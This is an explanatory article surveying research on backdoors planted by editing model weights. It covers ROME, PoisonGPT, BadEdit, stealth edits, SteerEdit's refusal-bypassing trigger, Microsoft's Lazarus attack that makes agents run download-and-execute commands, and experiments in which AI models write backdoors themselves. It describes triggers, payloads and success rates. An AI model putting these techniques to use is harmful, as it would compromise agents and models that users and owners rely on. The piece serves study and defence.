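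The editing methods mostly use a variation on this idea. They treat the whole list of activations as the key, and the second set of weights as a matrix that turns each key into a value. Suppose a layer has two neurons and adds two numbers to the stream, and its matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). For the key (1, 2), the first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2, so the value is (4, 2).

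An editor wants this key to produce (9, 7) instead, which is 5 more in each place. Adding (1, 2) to both rows raises each number by 5, because 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The new rows are (3, 3) and (1, 3).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the key to edit | (4, 2) | (9, 7) |
| (2, −1), perpendicular to it | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| (1, 1), partly similar to it | (3, 1) | (6, 4) |

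The edit changed all four weights, but the second key still produces its old value. Each number in that value changed by zero because the first two keys are perpendicular: 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. The third key is not perpendicular to the first, so its value also changes, by three-fifths as much as the first key's value. An edit like this one, in which every row of the change is a multiple of the same list of numbers, is called a rank-one update.

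### ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) turned this arithmetic into Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for changing the factual claims a language model outputs.

The researchers first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers contributed more at that token than attention did.

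To edit a fact, ROME takes the activations at that token as the key and searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer. It then writes the pair into one matrix. Real keys are rarely perpendicular, so ROME uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit how much the edit disturbs other keys.

The team tested ROME on false statements, including 2,000 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the question was reworded. The edit also slightly affected similar subjects. For these, the true answer was more probable in 83.0% of cases before the edit and 78.9% after it.

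An editor controls the chosen fact but not the false details the model generates around it. When ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. Each edit also works in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extends ROME beyond transformers by applying it to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

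### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the company Mithril Security, used ROME in 2023 to edit GPT-J so that it falsely answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but not that someone had tampered with it. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril said publicly that the model was malicious.

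Huynh and Hardouin report that the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1% on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark. That shows the edit did no broad damage. But they report no other benchmark, and ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space history. They also claim that the model answers accurately on everything except the target, a stronger claim than ROME's own results on similar subjects support. Mithril Security had a commercial interest, since it was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from.

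PoisonGPT is at best a crude backdoor. Its trigger is an ordinary question, so anyone who asks about the Moon landing gets the planted answer, and most of them will know it is wrong.

### BadEdit

A more useful trigger is a rare word that an attacker can put into any text. ROME can't reliably plant a backdoor for such a word with a single key, because the word's activations depend on the text around it. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) instead take a separate key from each of 15 example texts with the trigger inserted. They edit three neighbouring layers in small batches. At the same time, they write in the correct answers for the clean versions of the texts to protect the model's normal behaviour.

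The tests used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The last column of the table shows attack success after further training without the trigger. This was fine-tuning on the whole clean training set for the first two tasks and training on general instructions for the other two.

| Task | Payload | Attack success, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | "Negative" | 100%, 100% | 100%, 89.34% |
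| Sorting news by topic | "Sports" | 99.95%, 100% | 99.91%, 85.13% |
| Naming a person's mother tongue | "Hungarian" | 99.84%, 99.97% | 99.92%, 99.85% |
| Giving an opinion | Dislike of the topic | 96.40%, 96.92% | 82.50%, 84.39% |

BadEdit succeeded 91.59% to 100% of the time on three larger models (Falcon-7B and two versions of Llama 2). The edit took two minutes on GPT-2 XL. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15 examples succeeded only 73.65% of the time on the film reviews. It also cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5% to 33.4%, whereas BadEdit left it at 44.3%.

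Clean accuracy on the film reviews stayed at 57.80% after the edit, but this is weak evidence that the edit was harmless, since guessing between two answers would score about 50%. A test with a few solved examples in the prompt gives stronger evidence, because accuracy was 86.12% before the edit and 86.08% after it.

The backdoor was less robust to changes in the answer's wording. When the prompt called unfavourable reviews "bad" instead of "negative", attack success fell from 100% to 61.49% on GPT-2 XL and 58.33% on GPT-J. The edit had apparently tied the trigger partly to the word "negative" and only partly to an unfavourable judgement.

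### One neuron for one prompt

A rank-one update affects every input whose key is not perpendicular to the edited one, as the key (1, 1) in the small example shows. A neuron with a threshold, like the one in the original stealth attack, avoids this by staying at or near zero on most inputs. *Stealth edits to large language models*, by Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, shows how to plant such a neuron in a language model. The aim is similar to that of the attack on image classifiers, but the researchers construct and implant the trigger differently and use different mathematics, partly because an attacker can adjust an image little by little until it works as a trigger but can't do the same with words.

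The method overwrites the neuron with the smallest incoming weights in a feed-forward layer. The new incoming weights detect the representation of a single trigger prompt, and the new outgoing weights make the model produce a chosen response. Language models suit this method well because they routinely rescale their representations to lie roughly on the surface of a sphere, where a flat boundary can separate a small region around the trigger from everything else. The edit needs no training data or fine-tuning and can often be done on a laptop.

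How often other prompts set off the neuron depends on how widely the model's representations are spread. The number of dimensions is a poor guide to this, because the representations of text usually fill far fewer dimensions than the model has. The researchers use a measure called intrinsic dimension instead. Take two ordinary prompts at random, and check whether the first one's representation extends at least as far in the second one's direction as the second one's own does. If this is true for a share p of all pairs, the intrinsic dimension is

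n = −1 − log₂ p

(The full definition also allows a small tolerance.) If it is true for one pair in 1,024, n is 9. The chance that a random prompt activates the neuron is then at most 2^(−(n+1)/2), which is the square root of p. This limit is about 3% for n = 9 and about one in a million for n = 39.

The intrinsic dimension shows how precisely an owner can correct a single mistake in a model, or an attacker can plant one. Sutton and colleagues estimated it for Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and a version of Mamba, and found it highest about halfway through each model. They then made 1,000 separate edits from each of two collections of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the collection activated the new neuron. In the early layers, where the intrinsic dimension is low, the neurons were less selective and the edits disturbed the model's other answers more. Edits in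 the later layers also disturbed other answers, but mostly because the overwritten neuron was lost.

An attacker can make the trigger harder to find by adding typing errors to the prompt or putting an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia before it. The neuron then responds to that version of the prompt. In the middle and later layers, it rarely responds to versions with different errors. This precision also limits the attack, because each edit controls the answer to only one prompt.

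### Agreeing, then refusing

Some attackers want a trigger that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Earlier editing methods tried to create one by making the model begin its answer with a word such as "Sure" or "Yes". But the model writes one token at a time, and its safety training still affects every token after the first few. In an example from *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model altered by one such method, JailbreakEdit, was asked for ways to provoke hate crimes. It agreed to help, but then gave advice on how to avoid provoking them.

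Their own method, SteerEdit, changes the model's latent representations instead of its opening words. It uses activation steering, which subtracts the average representation of harmful requests, which the model refuses, from that of harmless requests, which it answers. Adding this difference to the representations while the model runs makes it more likely to comply. Ordinary steering needs altered software and affects every request, whereas SteerEdit writes the effect into the feed-forward weights so that the trigger's key produces it.

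A null-space constraint keeps the edit from affecting other requests. The attacker runs a large sample of clean prompts, including harmful ones without the trigger, and collects the keys they produce. The attacker then restricts the edit to the null space, which is the set of directions perpendicular to all of those keys. In the two-number example, if every ordinary key were a multiple of (2, −1), the editor could add any multiple of (1, 2) to either row without changing an ordinary result. A real model has few directions that are exactly perpendicular to every clean key. The method therefore also uses directions in which the clean keys have small components, so the protection is approximate.

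Yin and colleagues tested the method on 288 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used another language model to judge the answers. The last column gives the fallback rate, the gap between how often the model began by agreeing and how often it gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Harmful answers with the trigger | Without the trigger | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unaltered | 0.0% | 0.3% | 10.8% |
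| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakEdit | 38.5% | 1.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, SteerEdit | 60.0% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, unaltered | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, JailbreakEdit | 26.7% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, SteerEdit | 53.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unaltered | 5.9% | 4.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, JailbreakEdit | 30.2% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SteerEdit | 45.7% | 6.3% | 11.1% |

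SteerEdit reduces the problem on all three models, but the trigger still fails on 40% to 54% of the requests. The unaltered Qwen model already has a fallback rate of 36.9%, so a weak edit is not the only reason that model agrees to a request and then gives nothing harmful.

Without the constraint, the altered Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 63.7% of the requests that had no trigger. It also kept only 61.2% of its performance on three tests of general ability, compared with 98.6% when the constraint was used.

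### Common words and newer models

The constraint protects only inputs whose keys resemble those in the attacker's sample, and it can't separate a trigger from ordinary text if the trigger is ordinary too. When Yin and colleagues used a common English word as the trigger on Llama 3, the model gave harmful answers to 65.9% of requests with the trigger and 61.3% without it. A long, unusual phrase caused almost no such leakage, but the attack succeeded only 28.8% of the time. BadEdit also worked less well with common words. Its success rate on film reviews was 87.28% with "love" as the trigger, compared with 100% for rare words.

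BadEdit's high success rates come from tests with short outputs, often a single word, and its opinion test capped replies at 30 tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test harder tasks, such as answering questions about a whole document, or triggers that consist of a sentence or a grammatical pattern. SteerEdit's lower rates are not comparable because they come from a harder task, producing a complete harmful answer.

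The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues, a different team, reports that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models work less well on modern open-source ones. The StrongREJECT results loosely fit this, since JailbreakEdit and SteerEdit both did best on Llama 2, the oldest of the three models. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest model in the BadEdit, stealth-edit and SteerEdit experiments had only 13 billion weights.

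## How can idle neurons be made to control an AI agent?

A false answer does harm only if somebody believes it, but an AI agent can do harm directly by taking actions. An agent consists of a language model and surrounding software, called a harness. The harness reads the model's output, carries out any action written in the right format, such as a command, and adds the result to the text that the model processes next.

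Microsoft's Lazarus technique, published in November 2026, plants a backdoor in such a model by rewriting a few neurons that normally contribute almost nothing. Yuchen Zeng and colleagues describe it in *Lazare, veni foras*, Latin for "Lazarus, come forth". The attacker they consider can change the checkpoint before someone puts it into an agent, but cannot control the harness, the system prompt or the computer the agent runs on.

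### Why a short command is enough

A seven-token payload would do little in a chatbot, but in an agent it can be a command that downloads a longer program from the attacker's server and runs it. The model has to write the command only once, because the downloaded program does everything else. The number of edited neurons therefore limits the length of the command, but the damage depends on the agent's permissions.

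An agent confined to a test environment without internet access would issue the command and get an error. But if the agent had a command line, internet access and its user's saved passwords, the attacker would gain all three. Zeng and colleagues write that two widely used open-source agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, have all three by default. Triggering a backdoor in either program is roughly equivalent to letting the attacker log in as the user. Agents also work unattended for hours, so there may be nobody watching when the backdoor is triggered.

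Agents also offer more places for a trigger. It can be in the user's request, such as the name of a company the attacker wants to harm, or in something the agent comes across while working, such as the name of a server that holds live customer data. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in a model and set it to repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

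An error message of this kind contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for prompt injection has nothing to detect. Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a backdoor called MetaBackdoor, whose trigger also contains no instructions because it is the length of the input. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026), a long conversation can set it off without the user doing anything unusual. In one demonstration, the model wrote a call to a fake email tool, with the conversation history attached, in 75% of trials with conversations longer than 700 tokens. The researchers call this a proof of concept whose reliability depends on the model and on how it calls its tools.

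### A neuron with a gate

Lazarus works in the last feed-forward layer of a language model. In most current models, each neuron in such a layer has two lists of incoming weights, where the simpler neurons described so far have one. The first list, g, is the gate. The second, u, is called the up projection. Both apply to h, the residual stream after a rescaling step, and the neuron's activation is

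a(h) = silu(g·h) × (u·h)

The function silu(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) is a smooth approximation of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron multiplies its outgoing weights by its activation a(h) and adds the result to the residual stream.

Suppose h has only two numbers, the gate weights are (5, −5) and the up weights are (0.5, 0.5).

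| Text | h | Gate score, g·h | silu of the gate score | u·h | Activation, a(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | (3, 1) | 10 | 9.9995 | 2 | about 20 |
| Ordinary | (1, 3) | −10 | −0.00045 | 2 | about −0.001 |
| Ordinary, but a near miss | (1.9, 2.1) | −1 | −0.27 | 2 | about −0.54 |

The activation is about 22,000 times as large with the trigger as on the ordinary text in the second row. The outgoing weights determine how this affects the output. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a stored list of numbers for each token it can write, and the best match gets the highest score. The attacker points the neuron's outgoing weights towards the list for the payload token. Say each unit of activation raises that token's score by 0.5, and the token the model would otherwise have written is ahead by 6. With the trigger, the payload token gains 10 and wins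 by 4. On ordinary text, its score changes by about 0.0005, too little to matter. There are no later layers that could weaken the signal before it reaches the output.

The activation in the third row is negative, which would push the model slightly away from the payload token. If u·h were negative on the trigger, the activation would be negative there too, and the attack would fail. Lazarus avoids this by initially giving g and u the same direction. Both scores are then positive on the trigger and negative elsewhere, so their product is never negative.

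This requires a gate that can distinguish triggered text from ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the numbers entering the last layer contain enough information to do this by training a simple classifier on them. It distinguished triggered requests from ordinary ones with 98.0% accuracy in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, 99.8% in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B and 96.1% in Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, compared with 50% for guessing. About 50 examples can be enough to train such a classifier, according to a Russian news report, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026).

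The classifier's task was easier than the gate's, because the classifier could use a bias, which these neurons lack, and didn't have to distinguish one position in the payload from the next. Some of its accuracy may also have come from the context in which triggers appeared. Another classifier, trained on text from before a trigger appeared in the agent's work, still did better than chance at identifying the sessions in which one would follow. A gate could use the same clues and respond partly to the kind of task.

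### Neurons the model can spare

Like the stealth attacks that overwrite a neuron, Lazarus uses neurons the model doesn't need. An attacker can suppress these dormant neurons on ordinary inputs with almost no effect on the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues define them by their effect on the output, although news reports describe them as neurons that rarely activate. A neuron that is often active can still be dormant if its contribution makes no difference to the next token.

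To find dormant neurons, the researchers ran ordinary text through the model and selected the neurons that added least to the residual stream. From these they built a set one neuron at a time, each time adding the neuron that changed the model's predictions least when removed along with those already in the set. Testing neurons together matters because two neurons may each be safe to remove only if the other stays.

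The change was measured with KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. Even with 128 neurons silenced, the average stayed below 0.001 in both Qwen and Nemotron, which means that on average at most about 2.2% of the probability moves from some tokens to others. Nemotron has more than 12,000 neurons in its last layer, and an attack with a short payload needs fewer than ten.

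Whether a neuron appears idle depends on the text used to measure it. A neuron that is inactive on short questions might matter in long programming sessions, so the attacker needs a broad sample of ordinary text.

### One neuron for each token

A neuron always writes along the same line in the residual stream, and the activation only sets how far. The attacker therefore assigns one neuron to each token of the payload and trains each gate to respond to the trigger together with the payload tokens already written. With an invented payload of three words, each a single token, the chain would run like this:

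| Payload written so far | Neuron that fires | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | First | ring |
| ring | Second | the |
| ring the | Third | bell |

The model produces this sequence without any change to its software, because a language model always processes what it has already written before choosing the next token. "One reprogrammed neuron can inject one token," Papailiopoulos told TechRadar.

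Zeng and colleagues prove that P neurons are enough for a payload of P tokens if the model's internal states at the P positions are sufficiently distinct and the model can be pushed into ranking each token first. If the gates can also separate those states from every ordinary state in the attacker's sample, the attacker can make the new neurons' effect on that sample as small as they like. The proof does not guarantee this for other text.

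P neurons are not always necessary. The proof that fewer would fail relies on an extra assumption that rules out some plausible shortcuts. For example, a token the model would have written next anyway needs no neuron. The main experiments used seven neurons in Nemotron and six in Qwen for the same harmless test command, presumably because the two models split it into tokens differently.

An attacker can calculate the weights directly, but the results are rough. In practice, the gates activate slightly on some ordinary text, like the near miss in the table, and large outgoing weights magnify these activations. In Nemotron, with a trigger that appeared during the agent's work, the calculated edit had an average KL divergence of 2.82 on ordinary text. Training only the edited neurons for a few hundred steps reduced this to 0.0022. The training rewarded the payload after the trigger and penalised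 any change to ordinary predictions.

The researchers also had to correct a false association. These models often write out their reasoning before they act, and in some training examples the payload came straight after the marker that ends the reasoning. A gate could learn to respond to that marker, which also appears in ordinary sessions. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for making the payload more likely right after the marker when the trigger was absent.

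### Results on three models

The table shows results for triggers that appeared while the agent was working, either in a tool's output or in the model's own text. The last column is the average KL divergence on ordinary text.

| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Attack success | Change in ordinary predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
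| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

More examples improved the attack on the two models in different ways. Nemotron learned the payload from seven triggered examples and 16 ordinary ones, and adding more mainly reduced the side effects. In Qwen, the side effects were small from the start, but the attack worked only about half the time until the researchers added more examples.

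The attacker needs more than the 23 examples. Zeng and colleagues had already chosen the neurons using the ordinary examples in the full training set, about 1,600 for Nemotron. They also used a separate validation set of about 1,200 examples to pick the best of 18 versions of each edit. An attacker with only 23 examples in total would probably do worse.

On validation data, the chosen edit to Gemma succeeded 98.67% of the time when the trigger was a phrase in the user's request, and every time when the trigger appeared during the work. Validation figures tend to overstate success because the researchers use them to select the edit. With the second kind of trigger, Qwen's success rate was 98.19% on validation data but 83.7% on evaluation data. Success rates were also lower in longer sessions (eight model calls instead of two) for Qwen and for one of Gemma's two triggers. Nemotron's success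 rate stayed between 98.6% and 100% in every setting.

The edited Qwen models did slightly worse at ordinary work. The original completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and two edited versions completed 37 each. On 30 competition mathematics problems, each tried eight times, the original was right in 61.7% of attempts and the edited versions in 57.5% and 60.4%. Gaps of this size could be chance, and an owner who saw only the edited model's scores would have no reason to suspect tampering.

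### From recorded sessions to working agents

The researchers measured these success rates on recorded sessions. They gave the model a session up to the trigger and checked whether it predicted the first payload token, then supplied that token and checked the next one, and so on. If every prediction is right, a model that always writes its most likely token would produce the whole command. But many agents choose tokens with some randomness, and the recordings don't show whether a harness would have run the command.

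The test was also a weak check for leakage. No complete payload appeared in 2,169 ordinary sessions with Nemotron, but after every prediction the test fed the model the original text from the recording. If the first neuron had fired by mistake, the second would have received the ordinary token from the recording instead of the first payload token, and would probably not have fired, leaving the payload incomplete.

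When Zeng and colleagues let the edited Nemotron write freely, for up to two responses with real feedback from its tools, it leaked the payload in 0.14% of the same 2,169 sessions, or about three. At that rate, a service with 10,000 such sessions a day would accidentally issue the attacker's command about 14 times a day, and each time could leave a record for someone to find. With the trigger in the user's request, the model leaked the payload in none of 2,104 sessions. The attack still succeeded 98.9% of the time with the trigger in the request and 98.7% with the trigger in the agent's work.

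The choice of triggers makes the results harder to apply to a real attack. For triggers in the agent's work, the researchers picked words that occurred in about half of the agent sessions, which gave them plenty of natural examples. A real attacker would want a much rarer trigger, since a backdoor that went off in every second session would soon be noticed. Microsoft's best-known example, an agent that waits for the year 2027, is a demonstration without a measured success rate.

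Another obstacle is that harnesses use different formats. One might accept a plain command between two markers, while another requires a structured record with named fields and ignores anything else. An attacker who publishes a model can't know which harness a victim will use. To test whether one edit could work with several harnesses, the researchers trained it on 15 formats and tested Qwen on three. The payload was a command to delete a decoy folder, and an attempt counted as a success only if the whole action was exact, including punctuation.

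| Harness | Format in the training data? | Exact actions |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 74.8% |
| swe-agent | No | 40.0% |
| terminus-2 | Yes | 26.2% |

The 40% result in an unfamiliar format (22 of 55 sessions) suggests that the edit captured something more general than one fixed string. But this edit changed 60 neurons, about ten times as many as the main attack. The low score for terminus-2 comes mostly from punctuation errors. In 88 of its 96 failures, the model got every token of the command right but made a mistake elsewhere in the action. A strict harness would have rejected those attempts, but a more lenient one might have run some of them.

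All three models have openly available weights, and the largest has 31 billion of them. They are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The experiments don't cover models that send each token to a few of many specialised parts, as many large models do. Even so, Lazarus worked on newer and larger models than the fact-editing attacks had.

### How Claude Code found the idea

An AI system came up with the central idea, that an attacker could edit dormant neurons one by one and chain them to write a payload. In February 2026 Papailiopoulos asked Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, to investigate whether someone could plant a backdoor in a model without retraining it. According to TechRadar, Claude Code identified the dormant neurons and refined the attack over several experiments.

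Microsoft's blog post, which ITPro quotes, credits Claude Code with having "discovered most of this threat autonomously". The paper more narrowly credits it with the core insight and an early version of the method, and elsewhere calls the discovery the result of "a targeted use" of the tool. A person chose the question, and the researchers spent the following months working out the theory and testing the attack on other models and harnesses. Some of the underlying techniques were already public. Hong and colleagues had built backdoors by hand in image classifiers in 2022, and Sutton and colleagues had overwritten single neurons in language models in 2024. It is unclear how much Claude drew on such work.

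Zeng and colleagues reported the finding to security teams at Microsoft and at outside organisations, and published it about nine months after the discovery. In the meantime they worked on defences, and found that advanced AI agents could often spot the edits in a model's weights. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually give its maker time to issue a fix before they publish. No single maker could fix Lazarus, because it exploits spare neurons and a layer design that many models share. The paper still recommends delaying publication of severe discoveries of this kind to allow time for confidential analysis and work on defences.

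The idea might not have stayed secret for long. According to ITPro, Microsoft noted that researchers at Anthropic and MIT had seen similar results. Anyone with a capable programming agent could also have asked it the same question.

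## Can an AI system write the backdoor itself?

Researchers devised the calculations behind ROME, BadEdit and SteerEdit, and spent months turning an AI agent's idea into Lazarus. In November 2026 several teams tested whether a general-purpose language model can design and make such an edit by itself, from a plain description of the desired behaviour.

### Repairing a network by rewriting its weights

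The work began with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post that Takehi and three colleagues at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published on 2 November. In what they call weight-space programming, a language model (the editor) follows plain-language instructions to read and rewrite the weights of another network (the target). The editor receives the target's weights, along with a description of the target's layers and what it should do, and returns new values for some or all of the weights.

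*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) counts eight experiments in the post, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights in all of them. Astra had no tools in some experiments, while in others it could write Python code and run the target a limited number of times. One target was a network of 171,664 weights that failed to control a car in a physics game. Astra repaired it in a single reply, without tools, by changing 3.5% of the weights.

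The best-known repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to repeat its reasoning until it ran out of space. Astra, which could run code and test the model on practice problems, traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. According to a Russian news report, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), the share of answers that hit the length limit on a mathematics test fell from 93% to 33.1%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours. The edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical knowledge. When Takehi and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, Gemma's score did not improve significantly.

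They describe their results as very early, and most of the experiments were single runs. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an editor may find a successful edit by searching, without understanding the weights. An attacker could use an edit found either way, but searching requires a way to test each attempt.

### A backdoor is a short rule

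In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which Astra writes a network starting with every weight at zero. Astra's networks for the video game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original post. Two language models then separately translated one of these networks into an ordinary Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Astra had apparently devised a few rules, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and encoded them in the weights.

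Reading handwriting is much harder to reduce to a few rules. When Astra had to write a digit classifier without seeing any images, its networks were right 49.6% of the time on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit was 82.0% accurate, and ordinary training reached 96.7%.

A backdoor, however, can be a very short rule, such as "if this patch is white, answer 0." The editor can add this rule without changing what the target has learned about digits. An editor that can't write a good classifier may therefore still be able to plant a backdoor in one.

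### Five editors that could not test their work

Wang and colleagues asked five language models to write backdoors. The targets were a small digit classifier, a ResNet-18 network that classifies photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which sorted news articles into four categories. The trigger was a white patch in the lower right corner of a picture or the word "flag" at the end of an article. The payloads were the outputs "0", "airplane" and "Sports", respectively.

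The editors had no task data and could not run the target or calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The researchers tested each model only after the editor had finished, and did not give the editor the results.

All five editors achieved 100% attack success on the digit classifier, with no measurable change in clean accuracy or leakage, but their results differed on the other targets.

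| Editor | Weights changed, digits | Attack success, photographs | Clean accuracy, photographs | Attack success, news | Clean accuracy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered target) | – | 1.29% | 91.96% | 0.94% | 94.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
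| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

The digit classifier was an easy target because the corner is dark in ordinary digit images, so the weights that carry its signal have almost no effect on how those images are classified. An editor could use a few of those weights to activate one neuron and connect it to the score for 0. Wang and colleagues don't explain what Astra's six changes do, but an edit of this kind would leave clean accuracy unchanged.

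Photographs have no reliably dark corner, and every successful edit to that network reduced its accuracy. DeepSeek's version also classified 24.41% of ordinary photographs of other things as airplanes, which its owner would soon have noticed.

Only Astra planted a working backdoor in the language model. It changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total, whereas Hy4 changed more than 11 million without success. Astra also planted working backdoors in two other versions of the same model.

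Qwen only had to choose among four categories, so the result doesn't show that Astra could plant a longer payload. The trigger always came at the end of the article, just before the fixed request for a category, which may have made it easier to detect. Wang and colleagues also lack complete records of the editing attempts, so they can't say how often a new request would succeed or how often an editor would refuse.

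### Eighteen sessions with feedback

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave their editor much more help. The editor, a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set to low reasoning, worked on three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. In each session it received a description of the backdoor and about 770 labelled reviews of either films (IMDb) or businesses (Yelp). It could measure the target model's activations on a graphics processor, test an edit, and revise it. It had no access to gradients, and nobody told it which layer to change or what formula to use.

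The trigger was a lone section sign (§) after the word "Sentiment:", where the model outputs its label. When the sign was present, the model was meant to label favourable reviews negative and still label unfavourable ones correctly.

Across 18 sessions, attack success averaged 99.2% on new reviews of the kind the editor had worked with and 97.6% on the other kind. But when the editor had used business reviews to alter SmolLM3-3B, the largest target, success on film reviews averaged 91.4% and varied widely among the three sessions. The average session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 in fees for the editor.

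The editor needed the feedback because its first edits, which worked on 67% to 90% of the favourable reviews, also raised errors on near-matches of the trigger by up to 25 to 55 percentage points, depending on the target. Over an average of 3.8 versions, it reduced those errors by measuring the activations that the near-matches produced and adjusting the edit to cancel its response to them. Of its 436 calls to the algebra tool, 171 failed.

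In 17 sessions the editor altered a whole matrix, usually with the kind of low-rank update that ROME and BadEdit use. In the other session, on Llama-3.2-1B, it rewrote a single neuron in the last layer, changing 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on film reviews and 100% on business reviews, and errors on near-matches rose by at most 0.05 points. The neuron works much like one in Lazarus. Published editing methods may have been in the editor's training data, so these sessions are weak evidence that it invented either approach.

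### Near-matches and errors that cancel

A backdoor triggered by any section sign would be a poor one, even though its attack success rate would be high. Liu and colleagues therefore tested every review in five other forms: without the sign, with the sign inside the review, and with "Sentiment:" followed by two signs together, two signs separated by a space, or one sign and a full stop. The model should give its normal verdict on all five.

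They also counted errors on favourable and unfavourable reviews separately. In this invented example, a model judges 1,000 reviews of each kind, none with the exact trigger:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable reviews called negative | 50 | 90 |
| Unfavourable reviews called positive | 50 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

An edit that makes the model more likely to answer "negative" everywhere could leak the payload onto 40 more favourable reviews and correct 40 mistakes on unfavourable ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The measured shifts were smaller. On clean reviews of the kind the editor hadn't seen, the altered Llama models' error rate rose by 0.73 points on favourable reviews and fell by 0.55 points on unfavourable ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although about 46 of roughly 4,100 answers had changed.

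Edits based on business reviews, which are shorter and more uniform than film reviews, transferred less well. On film reviews, they raised the worst error rate on near-matches by 8.75 to 10.50 points, depending on the target, whereas edits based on film reviews raised it by less than 5 points on business reviews.

### Why WeightBench is less impressed

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) conclude in *WeightBench* that leading AI agents "cannot yet patch language models". Their benchmark has 42 tasks on networks ranging from about 2,000 to 7 billion weights, and in 13 of them the editor must repair a fault. Each task is scored from 0 to 1 by multiplying the improvement by penalties for damage to other abilities, large edits and heavy use of computing. An edit that achieves half the possible improvement and causes a 10% loss elsewhere scores at most 0.4.

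On the repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404 and DeepSeek v4-flash 0.187. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.571 but attempted only nine of the 13. Four tasks involved models stuck in reasoning loops, the fault Astra had repaired in Qwen. Opus scored above zero on three of these and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one. The other two models tested did not score above zero on any.

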